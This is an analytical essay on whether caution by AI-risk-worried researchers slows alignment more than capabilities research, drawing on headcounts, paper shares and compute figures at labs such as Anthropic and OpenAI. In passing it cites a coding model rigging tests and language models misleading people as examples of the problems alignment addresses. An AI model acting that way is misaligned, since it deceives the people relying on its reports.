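# Alignment and capabilities research compared: size, incentives and the cost of caution

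## What is being compared, and why caution could fall unequally

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. An example is training a larger language model on more text so that it can solve harder programming problems. Alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, such as training a model that writes code to report when its program fails a test instead of rigging the test. AI safety is the wider field, which also includes evaluation, the prevention of misuse, security and policy. A team that checks whether a chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen is doing AI safety work but not alignment research.

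Capabilities research is much larger than alignment research. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Some people who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe respond with caution, which here means holding back actions for fear that they speed up dangerous AI. They turn down jobs at AI companies, keep their results to themselves, or call for a pause in development. Caution also slows alignment, because some of what people hold back would have helped with it. The dispute is over whether caution slows alignment more than it slows capabilities.

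### Where the boundary runs

Every number in that dispute depends on where one draws the line between alignment and capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This makes models more likely to follow instructions and better at completing tasks. Counting RLHF as alignment research therefore gives a larger alignment field, and a smaller imbalance, than counting it as capabilities research.

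Published definitions differ too. Casper and Mindermann define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". They distinguish it from control, which is monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and they leave policy research out of their scope. They warn that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent to theirs.

The measured imbalance between capabilities and alignment research can depend heavily on who counts as an alignment researcher. *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026) counts only people who work directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It lists the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. A commenter who also counted work on today's models put the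 figure at "a few hundred people". If the number of capabilities researchers is held fixed, a broader definition that raises the alignment count from 30 to 300, for example, cuts the measured imbalance tenfold.

Capabilities research is no easier to define. Much machine-learning research improves performance at narrow jobs, such as reading medical scans, and does little for the general-purpose systems that worry people. Whether this work is counted also changes the ratio. Automatic sorting doesn't remove the problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to estimate, from each publication's title, the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no. This is a sensible way to sort a long list, but a title gives little information about a paper that contributes to both safety and capabilities.

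Some proposals deliberately combine alignment and capabilities research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses an idea from Greenblatt and Stastny, who want to speed up the particular AI skills that alignment research needs without advancing general capabilities too much. But an AI that is good at alignment research has to be good at AI research, so work meant to help alignment also produces a more capable AI. The definitions above sort work by its purpose, which at least gives a rule to follow, but the side effects on capabilities then need a separate estimate.

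### Who does the holding back

The claim at issue starts from who worries. People who worry about AI risk make up a large share of alignment researchers and a small share of capabilities researchers, so caution that only the worried practise falls mainly on alignment. The fullest statement of it is *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), an essay by a writer who goes by 307th on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. ("Timelines" are estimates of how soon very powerful AI will arrive.)

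To illustrate the claim with invented numbers, suppose 80% of alignment researchers and 5% of capabilities researchers worry, and each worried person holds back a quarter of their work. Alignment loses 20% of its effort and capabilities loses 1.25%. If progress is proportional to effort, work that would have taken ten years takes twelve and a half years in alignment and about ten years and seven weeks in capabilities.

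In the same example, with a hundred capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher, capabilities loses more effort in absolute terms, 1.25 units for every 0.2 that alignment loses. But if the danger is that capabilities arrive before alignment is ready, the proportional losses are the relevant ones, because they determine which field gets there first.

The premise is hardly in doubt for alignment researchers but less certain for capabilities researchers. One commenter under the essay observes that people who read the literature on AI danger tend to come away worried, and then compete for a limited number of safety jobs. For capabilities researchers, 307th offers only a "subjective impression" that worry is a minority position among AI researchers. Commenters also cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer put the chance of an AI catastrophe at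 5% and the mean was 14%. Only 162 people answered that question, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Even a researcher who answers 5% sees some danger. The claim depends on how many capabilities researchers would actually hold something back, which a survey about probabilities doesn't measure.

The effect of caution also depends on its form. When a capabilities researcher quits, the field loses all their future work, whereas an alignment researcher who declines to publish one paper still has the result, as do any colleagues who have seen it.

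### The essay's case against withdrawal

307th divides attempts to slow AI into three kinds, according to whom they bind. Government enforcement, through regulation or bans, binds everyone, or at least a large group not selected for concern about AI risk. Voluntary coordination would be an agreement among companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to pause capabilities work, and it can bind only companies already worried about AI risk. Individual withdrawal is caution by single people or groups, and it binds only them. In the essay, 307th argues only against individual withdrawal, and thinks nearly all forms of it do more harm than good.

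Withdrawal takes three forms. Some people leave or avoid capabilities work, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has publicly asked them to. Some alignment researchers avoid certain topics or keep results private, as MIRI did when it made non-disclosure its default in 2018. And some people avoid anything connected to AI, including investing in AI companies and building apps on language models.

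Leaving capabilities work has the most drawbacks. The labs carry on with staff who care less about the risk, so less careful people build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans. Alignment jobs disappear, because the companies that hire alignment researchers are the ones worried about the risk, and 307th says the field already has more qualified applicants than posts. The remaining alignment research gets worse without the labs' computing power, know-how and newest systems, and the people who build those systems lose interest in reading it. If everyone who worries about the risk leaves AI research, the remaining researchers will agree that it isn't real, and a government considering a pause will hear that from its experts.

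When alignment researchers withhold their work, the people building the most advanced systems can't use it. Researchers also narrow their choice of topics and stop talking freely to one another. 307th adds the stronger point that working out how to build an aligned general intelligence necessarily involves knowing how to build a general intelligence. Promising alignment work will therefore tend to have uses in capabilities, and a researcher who avoids everything with such uses will avoid the work most likely to succeed. It does the least harm when people worried about AI risk withdraw from AI more generally, but start-ups, app developers and online communities then have fewer people who will defend the concern or think about risk when they put AI to use.

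Several of these costs drew objections. One commenter thought the political argument was backwards, because researchers whose salaries depend on building AGI are unconvincing when they warn about its dangers. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent computer scientists who warn about AI, are credible partly because they don't work at the top labs, the commenter said. 307th replied that the two had gained their standing by publishing capabilities research. That does seem to be how they made their names, but as the commenter said, a shortage of new researchers like Bengio would take decades to show.

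Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepted that most of the drawbacks were real but rejected the blanket conclusion. He would keep quiet about an idea that anyone who builds AGI will have to discover along the way, continue thinking about it in private, and discuss it freely once somebody else publishes it. This delays some open discussion among alignment researchers but avoids giving capabilities researchers the idea early. In such cases he calls not publishing "a clear win". He decides each case separately, finds it stressful, and says he never knows whether he got it right.

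The essay is weakest on the benefits of withdrawal. 307th says that individual withdrawal can only slow AI, not stop it, because plenty of researchers see no danger and will carry on. The essay asserts that this slowdown is minor and nowhere near worth the downsides, but it doesn't quantify either. Challenged on this, 307th answered that the trade is bad on pretty much any view of what a delay is worth, which could be true if the delay is tiny. The essay shows that withdrawal has downsides people had been ignoring, but leaves open whether they outweigh the benefits.

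### If alignment is mainly theory

Another commenter under the essay argued that the asymmetry runs the other way, making caution the better bet whether alignment depends more on theory or on experiments. If the best alignment work is theoretical, needing mathematics and clear concepts more than large models, then alignment can do without the labs' newest systems, and heeding caution slows it little. Ignoring caution would speed up capabilities for the sake of less useful experiments. If the theorists are wrong and experiments matter most, heeding their caution does slow alignment, but on this commenter's account it slows capabilities even more.

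The second half of that argument depends on capabilities researchers doing much of the holding back. If a whole lab stops training larger models, capabilities may well lose more than alignment does. If only individuals withdraw, and few of them work on capabilities, the invented numbers above apply and alignment loses proportionally more. The commenter was picturing labs that stop their capabilities work, which is closer to voluntary coordination than to the individual withdrawal that 307th argues against.

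The first half depends on whether theoretical work is enough, and opinion leans toward thinking it isn't. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, expects the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to be empirical, measured by either hours or credit. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues from intellectual history that most fields made no progress without a steady supply of new evidence. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so a safety method that shows no sign of working now probably won't work later.

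General relativity is the standard counterexample, and it came up in the comments on *PSA*. Einstein published the field equations in 1915, and a century later a detector first picked up the gravitational waves he had predicted. But one exception doesn't make theory's track record good. A better reply in the same thread is that theory does have a poor record, but this doesn't strengthen the case for experiment, because an experiment on a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. Theory would then be the only option left, however poor its chances.

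*Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022) takes the experimental view furthest. It argues that capabilities research gives alignment researchers their material, since nobody could study how language models mislead people until language models existed. Critics answered that capabilities research also leaves those researchers less time. One critic used made-up figures to illustrate the choice between ten years to work on the problem, with the kind of AI that will matter visible only in the last two years, and six years with it visible throughout.

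Some people defend capabilities work on the ground that it produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares objects that units of alignment work are not interchangeable. In his toy model, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of them side by side, in five-year chunks. The other 100 come as four chunks that can run at the same time but each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years off, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if doing so delivers all 900 of the parallel years. The figures are only illustrative, but if anything like them holds, calculating that a field has lost, say, 20% of its work misses what matters, because extra people cannot make up for the lost years.

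The experimental side has weakened somewhat since 2022 because capable models now exist. A commenter on *Confused why* was already saying then that language models gave alignment researchers plenty to do without further advances. This supports the case for not building a stronger system, but not the case for keeping quiet about experiments on present models, which other researchers could use today. An alignment field that relies mostly on experiments would probably lose less from holding off on stronger systems than from keeping its experiments private.

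### What a judgement needs

The effort ratio, R, is capabilities effort divided by alignment effort in the same unit. The unit might be papers, computing power or full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time. When R is measured in FTE, it shows how many times larger the proportional loss is when one full-time researcher leaves alignment rather than capabilities. For example, if there are 300 full-time alignment researchers and R is 100, there are 30,000 in capabilities, so losing one researcher would remove 1/300 of the alignment workforce or 1/30,000 of the capabilities workforce.

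Spillover is capabilities progress that results from alignment work. The spillover weight, k, is the capabilities progress that one unit of alignment effort causes, measured in units of capabilities effort. If k is 0.5, two alignment researchers advance capabilities as much as one capabilities researcher does. A technique like RLHF could have a k well above the field's average. Comparing k with R gives the break-even point at which withholding research begins to set alignment back proportionally more than capabilities.

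Incentives determine whether someone else does the work that cautious researchers decline. Companies have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions, so if a worried researcher declines that work, somebody else will probably do it. They have less reason to do work with a high alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts to make a system aligned. In capabilities research, a lab with money and many applicants can fill a post that a worried engineer turns down.

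Each kind of caution needs its own estimate of how much it slows alignment research and capabilities research. For example, a legal limit on large training runs applies even to researchers who think the danger is nonsense, whereas a decision to withhold a paper restricts only the people who wrote it.

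## Counting the researchers on each side

Measuring R in people requires a headcount of each field. Several people have made rough counts of AI safety researchers, but nobody seems to have published a sound count of capabilities researchers, so any R measured this way is partly a guess.

To compare the two fields, a counter decides what work qualifies as safety research, lists the organisations that do it, and estimates how many FTEs each one has. The counter then finds a figure for capabilities research, using a similarly strict definition, and states how far off the result could be and in which direction. Listing organisations and estimating their staff from public information takes patience, but finding a figure for capabilities is much harder.

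### McAleese's list of organisations

The fullest count of the safety side is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In 2022, McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). His figures for 2025 are 604 and about 500, for a total of roughly 1,100 people.

He searched the web for organisations, looked at their team pages and LinkedIn profiles, and checked what they had published and who was involved. He called his figure for each one an "intuitive guess". His list gives the UK government's AI Security Institute 50 full-time-equivalent technical staff, Anthropic 40, the model-testing organisation METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Most of the others have ten or fewer, and several are one person.

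The totals don't quite agree. The text lists 629 FTEs at 70 technical organisations, or 604 without three that have closed. The table's rows also add up to 629, but its printed total is 645, apparently left over from an earlier version that included Apart Research twice. For non-technical work, the text gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations and the table gives 489 at 45.

These discrepancies are only 2% or 3%, and the individual rows are much less certain. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. A commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had already passed 40. Some of the non-technical entries are too high. The list puts Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25, but someone who works there guessed that a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very advanced AI.

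The technical list also covers more than alignment research. Excluding the organisations McAleese files under evaluation (100 FTEs), security (21), control (11), forecasting (5) and the risk of locking in bad institutions or values (2) leaves 465 technical FTEs. This is a crude way to isolate alignment, because he puts each organisation in only one category, and one that mainly tests models may also have a few people working on alignment. The 465 is probably still too high, because 189 of them are in a miscellaneous category that also includes work on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules.

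### Glass.ai's count at four labs

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI for staff figures, but they gave her none. She then had Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, estimate the figures from outside. It estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Olson (2026) published the estimate in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

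Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff who did safety-related work. According to the full column, which Mint reprinted, the firm included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people to report flaws). The work that counted ranged from aligning models with human values to making them secure and keeping them from sending users into psychosis. Some bug-bounty participants may not be employees, in which case they shouldn't be counted in a share of the workforce.

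Three of the labs said the estimates were too low. Anthropic, which was counted as having 119 safety staff, said that figure "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that all its key teams did safety work. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive safety team. None of the three gave its own figure, and xAI didn't respond.

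They could easily be right. A web crawl misses people whose profiles don't say what they do, and Olson concedes that the analysis probably left out relevant staff. But outsiders have to rely on LinkedIn because only the labs have personnel records, and an objection without a number doesn't help anyone improve the estimate.

### Why Anthropic has 40 people in one count and 119 in the other

Most of the difference comes from the definitions. McAleese counted teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and he estimated their size partly from published research. Glass.ai counted anyone with a job in making AI safe. An engineer who protects Claude, Anthropic's model, from hackers would be in the Glass.ai figure but probably not in McAleese's.

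Research output is also a poor guide to how many people put safety measures into products. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that frontier labs treat this as a separate job from safety research. Researchers try out new ideas, and engineers then build the successful ones into a working model without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Labs often fill these engineering posts with existing staff, who may publish nothing and have no mention of safety in their job titles, so both counts could miss them.

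Anthropic also grew between the two counts. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. If it grew at a steady rate, its workforce rose by about 64% in the six months between McAleese's count, in September 2025, and Olson's column. If the safety teams had grown at the same rate, McAleese's 40 would have become 66, and differences in definitions and methods would account for the remaining gap of 53 people.

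The figure of 40 is better for alignment research, and 119 is better for AI safety as a whole. Switching between them partway through an argument changes Anthropic's ratio threefold.

### Part-time work, missing groups and revised years

McAleese's count could omit a lot of part-time work. He acknowledges that labs may have many employees who work on safety some of the time. If, hypothetically, 500 engineers at one lab each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 50 FTEs, more than he counts at any lab. He could also miss university researchers who test models for one project and work on alignment for the next without belonging to any safety organisation.

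The list of organisations is also narrow. Most of the groups on it describe their work as AI safety, and one reader pointed out that many Chinese groups are missing, including some that describe their work the same way. The reader suggested calling the result the number of people at AI safety organisations, which fairly describes what McAleese measured.

Another commenter noticed that the figures for past years keep going up. McAleese's model put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50 when he published it in 2022, but at more than 100 in the 2025 version. One explanation is that each time he updates the list, he finds groups that had already been working for years. If so, he is presumably missing similar groups now, and the commenter calculated that the true number would be 50% to 100% higher than the current figure, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

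McAleese agreed that a longer list of organisations might explain part of the rise, but he had also changed his model. In the 2022 version, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In the 2025 version, each has its current staff in every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This change inflates the counts for early years but is not evidence that he is missing people today. An undercount of 50% to 100% is therefore probably too high an estimate, although the part-time staff and missing groups suggest that the true number is higher than 604.

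### The missing count of capabilities researchers

Not everyone at the big labs who works outside safety is a capabilities researcher. Olson's 11,000 includes employees of every kind, and companies of this size have salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and accountants. The same is true of the 5,300 at Anthropic, a figure that thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found on page 228 of the company's stock-market filing.

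Combining a newer company total with an older count of safety staff can also overstate the number of employees per safety worker. Anthropic had 119 safety staff in March 2026 and, assuming steady growth, about 3,100 employees, or 26 for each safety worker. Dividing its September total of 5,300 employees by the March safety count gives 45.

The total is too high as a count of researchers at those four labs, but it leaves out those at Meta, at Chinese companies, in universities and in start-ups. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a report in *The Economist* that 29 new research labs opened in two years and raised $23 billion. Some of these are hard to place on either side. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence and that it means to advance capabilities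 while keeping safety ahead, so its researchers could count as working on alignment, capabilities or both.

The figure people cite for the whole field dates from 2022, when Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, said that more than 100,000 researchers were working on capabilities and only about 100 on technical safety. McAleese thought the capabilities number should be far lower, though he didn't give his own estimate, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. Todd's figure seems to include people who work on narrow uses such as reading medical scans, most of whom McAleese would leave out.

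There is no sound estimate for 2025 or 2026. The best recent substitute is probably Olson's total minus safety staff, about 10,600 people, but that is only a rough upper limit for those four labs.

### Calculating R

The table divides each of the two capabilities figures by three counts of safety researchers. Column R covers alignment research in the strict sense, and the other columns use a wider field.

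| Capabilities figure | Alignment research only (465) | Technical AI safety (604) | All AI safety (about 1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-safety staff at four labs, 2026 (about 10,600) | 23 | 18 | 10 |
| Todd's figure for the whole field, 2022 (100,000) | 215 | 166 | 91 |

Narrow definitions on both sides, which set alignment research against the leading labs, give a ratio of 10,600 ÷ 465, or about 23. Wide definitions on both sides give 100,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 91. The extremes in the table, 10 and 215, come from using a narrow definition on one side and a wide one on the other. Someone could therefore use real numbers to make the imbalance look enormous, by comparing everyone in machine learning with a few hundred alignment researchers, or modest, by comparing only the leading labs with the wide count of alignment researchers.

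Most of the spread in the ratio comes from the capabilities side. Changing the capabilities figure moves the ratio by a factor of more than 9, compared with 2.4 for changing the definition of safety. One lab disclosing how many of its staff work on capabilities would probably narrow the range more than better lists of small safety organisations would.

The errors described above would also change the figures in the table. If only half of the non-safety staff at the four labs do capabilities research, the 23 becomes 11. If McAleese has also missed half of the alignment researchers, it halves again, to about 6. Todd's figure is three years older than the counts beneath it. If capabilities research had grown by 35% a year, that figure would have reached almost 250,000 by 2025, and R for alignment research would have reached about 530.

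By headcount, the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers (R) could be anywhere from about 6 to about 500. That range is too wide for a single figure to be meaningful, but even if R is 6, each departure removes a much larger share of the alignment workforce than of the capabilities workforce.

These shares treat every researcher as equally productive. A commenter on the 2022 count brought up Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's output comes from the square root of the number of people in it. Among 465 alignment researchers, that would be about 22 people, each producing on average 2.3% of the field's output. Among 10,600 capabilities researchers, it would be 103 people producing about 0.5% each. Losing one of these people would then reduce alignment's output by about five times as large a share as it would reduce capabilities' output, instead of 23 times.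 Five is roughly the square root of 23, and the same relationship holds for any R. If Price's law is even approximately right, the ratio of headcounts exaggerates how unequal the losses are when the most productive people withdraw.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the safety field is large enough for its task. McAleese compared the field with about 2,000 researchers on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 3,000 on the Human Genome Project, using figures he got from ChatGPT with web search. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A safety field of 465, or even 604, is well below the numbers in his comparison. A commenter replied to McAleese that a few thousand might be enough, but having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

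### Whether the gap is widening

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his data and found that the number of technical safety FTEs had grown by 21% a year since 2010. A commenter guessed that capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year. At 35%, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers, R, would grow each year by a factor of 1.35 ÷ 1.21, or about 1.116. After five years it would be about 1.7 times as large, so an R of 23 would grow to about 40. If capabilities grew by 30% a year, the ratio would be about 1.4 times as large after five years, and at 40% it would be about 2.1 times as large.

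The commenter based the range on a few facts. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled in size over the same four years, or at least 32% a year. The number of machine-learning papers doubled roughly every two years, or 41% a year. The employee figures again include everyone on the payroll, and a lab that has just started selling a popular product hires many people who do no research. Anthropic's growth from 940 to 5,300 employees is about 170% a year, but we can't assume that its research teams grew that fast.

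The 21% growth estimate is probably too low. The 2025 model gives every organisation its current staff in all past years, so it only counts growth from new organisations. If a lab's safety team has grown from five people to 40, the model counts 40 in every year.

The growth rate also depends heavily on the period and the starting figure. On the 2025 list, organisations that already existed in 2022 have 386 FTEs, which implies growth of 16% a year to reach 604. Comparing McAleese's two published counts, 300 and 604, gives 26%, though some of that increase comes from the list being longer. One commenter remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, where the model has about 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure for that year was too high. If the field started from 30, it grew by 35% a year, as fast as the guess for capabilities, and the gap didn't widen.

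That last figure is probably too high, since the 2025 list includes security firms and other groups that the commenter might not have counted in 2015. With capabilities still at 35%, the other two rates would make the ratio 2.1 times as large after five years (at 16%) or 1.4 times as large (at 26%). Capabilities headcount has more likely than not been growing faster than alignment headcount, but the factor of 1.7 could easily be too high or too low.

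McAleese says non-technical safety work has grown by about 30% a year and that a straight line fits the data well. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage rate must fall over time rather than stay at 30%. The commenter who compared the two fields thought governance was growing more slowly than technical safety, even over the last three years.

No fuller census has appeared since Olson's column in March 2026. The field has probably grown, since training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field. It is unclear how many of them have found work in it. Managers interviewed by MATS Research said they had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. Headcounts will become less informative as AI systems do more of the research, a change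 Anthropic has begun to track in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

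## Comparing papers, computing power and work done by AI

A headcount counts a researcher working alone the same as one directing a hundred AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The resulting error has grown from small to large since 2022. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. The company had about 5,300 employees a month later.

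Claude also "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the definition of leading, in which the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That is one step short of full autonomy on the scale Anthropic used. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large chunks under close human direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

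One engineer therefore gets more done than before, though nobody knows how much more. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder notes that the company thinks this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. Counting agents instead of people doesn't help, because an agent tidying up a file and an agent running a week of experiments would each count as one. The alternatives are to compare what the two fields publish, what they spend, or how much computing power (compute) they use.

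### Papers and money

The usual estimate is that 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. It comes from *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which sorted the papers automatically and used a safety category wider than alignment. That is 49 other papers for every safety paper, but as with Todd's headcount, the other papers include work on narrow uses of AI.

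The figure stops at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and papers have since become a worse guide to what the leading companies do. Labs have commercial reasons to keep better training methods secret and fewer reasons to hide safety results, so counting their papers probably overstates safety's share of their research. Each paper also counts once, whether the research took one laptop or thousands of chips.

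There is too little spending data to support a ratio of safety to capabilities research. A useful comparison would need a lab's research budget divided between the two. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on compute went to something other than serving paying customers. That puts a rough bound on research spending but doesn't show how much of it went to safety. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use, but this is a target, not a measure of actual spending.

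### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how it divides its computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of its AI R&D compute (the compute it uses to develop models rather than serve customers) went to safety work. Dividing the other 94% by this 6% gives an effort ratio, R, of about 16.

This ratio covers all of the AI safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as parts of that work. If half of the 6% was alignment research, which is only a guess, R for alignment would be about 32.

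Anthropic called the estimate conservative because its capabilities share included compute that served safety and capabilities equally. If that compute were 4% of the total, splitting it evenly would raise safety's share to 8% and lower R to 11.5.

Others would draw the line more strictly still. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, class compute as capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects". Under that rule, RLHF would be capabilities work even at a lab that did it purely for safety, and Anthropic's 6% would shrink. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to put doubtful cases under capabilities, because they want a definition that companies can't get around by relabelling their work. That is a good reason to be strict when writing a rule, but not when estimating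 how much alignment research gets done. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, so theoretical work done on a whiteboard would not count.

That last problem affects Anthropic's figure too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Safety research could therefore use 6% of the compute but involve a larger share of the researchers.

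A single week is also a small sample. Training a large model takes a lot of compute for a limited time, so the safety share could rise or fall even if the safety teams change nothing. If those teams use 6 units and everyone else's use drops from 94 units to 60 when a training run ends, safety's share goes from 6% to 9%. Anthropic says it intends to publish the figure regularly, which would show how much it varies.

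### What the 12% measures

Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, and press accounts differ on what it means. Soni and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself, as does Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an Israeli account published the day after the announcement. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), published five weeks later, reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all AI R&D compute. That figure would measure automation rather than safety.

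The reading in Soni's report is much more likely to be correct. Several outlets reached it separately within a day or so. It also fits *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, where Ghaffary more loosely puts the safety share at 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research. The EconoTimes version doesn't fit any of the other reports.

If so, the share of compute used for AI-led research was about 2.1 times as high in safety as in capabilities. Safety had 6% of all R&D compute but 12% of the AI-led part, and capabilities had the other 94% and 88%. For AI-led work alone, R was about 7.

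Agents' work can take up a larger share of safety teams' compute even if safety researchers rely on agents no more than anyone else does. Capabilities teams spend much of their compute on training large models, which uses chips for weeks whether or not an agent set up the job, and safety teams do less of that. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that Anthropic's alignment researchers are falling behind in using AI.

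### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. People often shorten this to "20% of its compute", which makes the pledge sound more than three times as large as Anthropic's 6%.

OpenAI pledged a share of all the compute it had secured "to date", and when compute grows fast, that fixed amount soon becomes a much smaller share of the total. Suppose a lab sets aside a fifth of its present capacity for four years, and its total capacity doubles each year. The reserved part is 20% of the total in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth, which comes to 5.3% of the lab's compute over the whole period. The doubling is hypothetical, but any rapid growth has a similar effect. OpenAI's pledge also has a different base from Anthropic's 6%, which leaves out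 compute that serves customers.

OpenAI seems not to have kept the pledge. It had assigned the work to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, but both left in May 2024 and the company then disbanded the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*) that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His sources were about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. Their accounts are testimony rather than a record of usage, but they agree with what Leike said under his own name.

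OpenAI could in principle have made up the shortfall later with other teams. Checking whether it did would require usage figures like Anthropic's, along with a definition of alignment. For measuring R, a pledge of compute isn't evidence of effort until someone shows that the researchers used it.

### What more compute would buy

Compute and people both contribute to research, and a simple way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for factories and whole economies:

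research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. They add up to 1, so a lab that doubles both its researchers and its compute doubles its output. Doubling only a safety team's compute raises its output by 37% (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37), while doubling only its people raises it by 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). To double its output without adding people, the team would need 4.7 times as much compute.

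These exponents are guesses. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who stresses that colleagues disagree with him, thinks that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would roughly double the pace of R&D. That implies a labour exponent of about 0.55, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a more pessimistic guess that doubling progress would take about a fivefold speed-up in labour, which implies a labour exponent of 0.43. If the exponents still add up to 1, compute's is 0.57. Gan sets compute's exponent at 0.5 for capabilities research. Doubling compute would therefore raise the pace of research by 48% on Redwood's guess and 41% on Gan's assumption, a small difference for this comparison.

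It matters much more that all three are about capabilities research or a lab's R&D as a whole. If alignment depends more on people, its labour exponent might be 0.75, and doubling the compute would add only 19%. For pure theory it might add nothing. The function also assumes that a team of any size can always make some use of extra chips, but if each experiment needs a person to think of it, the extra chips go unused.

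AI agents have the opposite effect, because they run on compute. A team that gets more chips can use some for experiments and some for agents that design the experiments, so it in effect gains labour too. Where agents can do a researcher's job, doubling compute comes closer to doubling output, so 37% is too low. I would be surprised if one number held across alignment research, from theory to automated testing.

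Such a transfer would reduce capabilities output only slightly. If Anthropic raised safety from 6% to 12% of its R&D compute and took all of it from capabilities, capabilities compute would fall from 94 units to 88. With the same exponents, capabilities output would drop by about 3% while safety output rose by 37%. The percentages differ so much because safety starts with so little compute.

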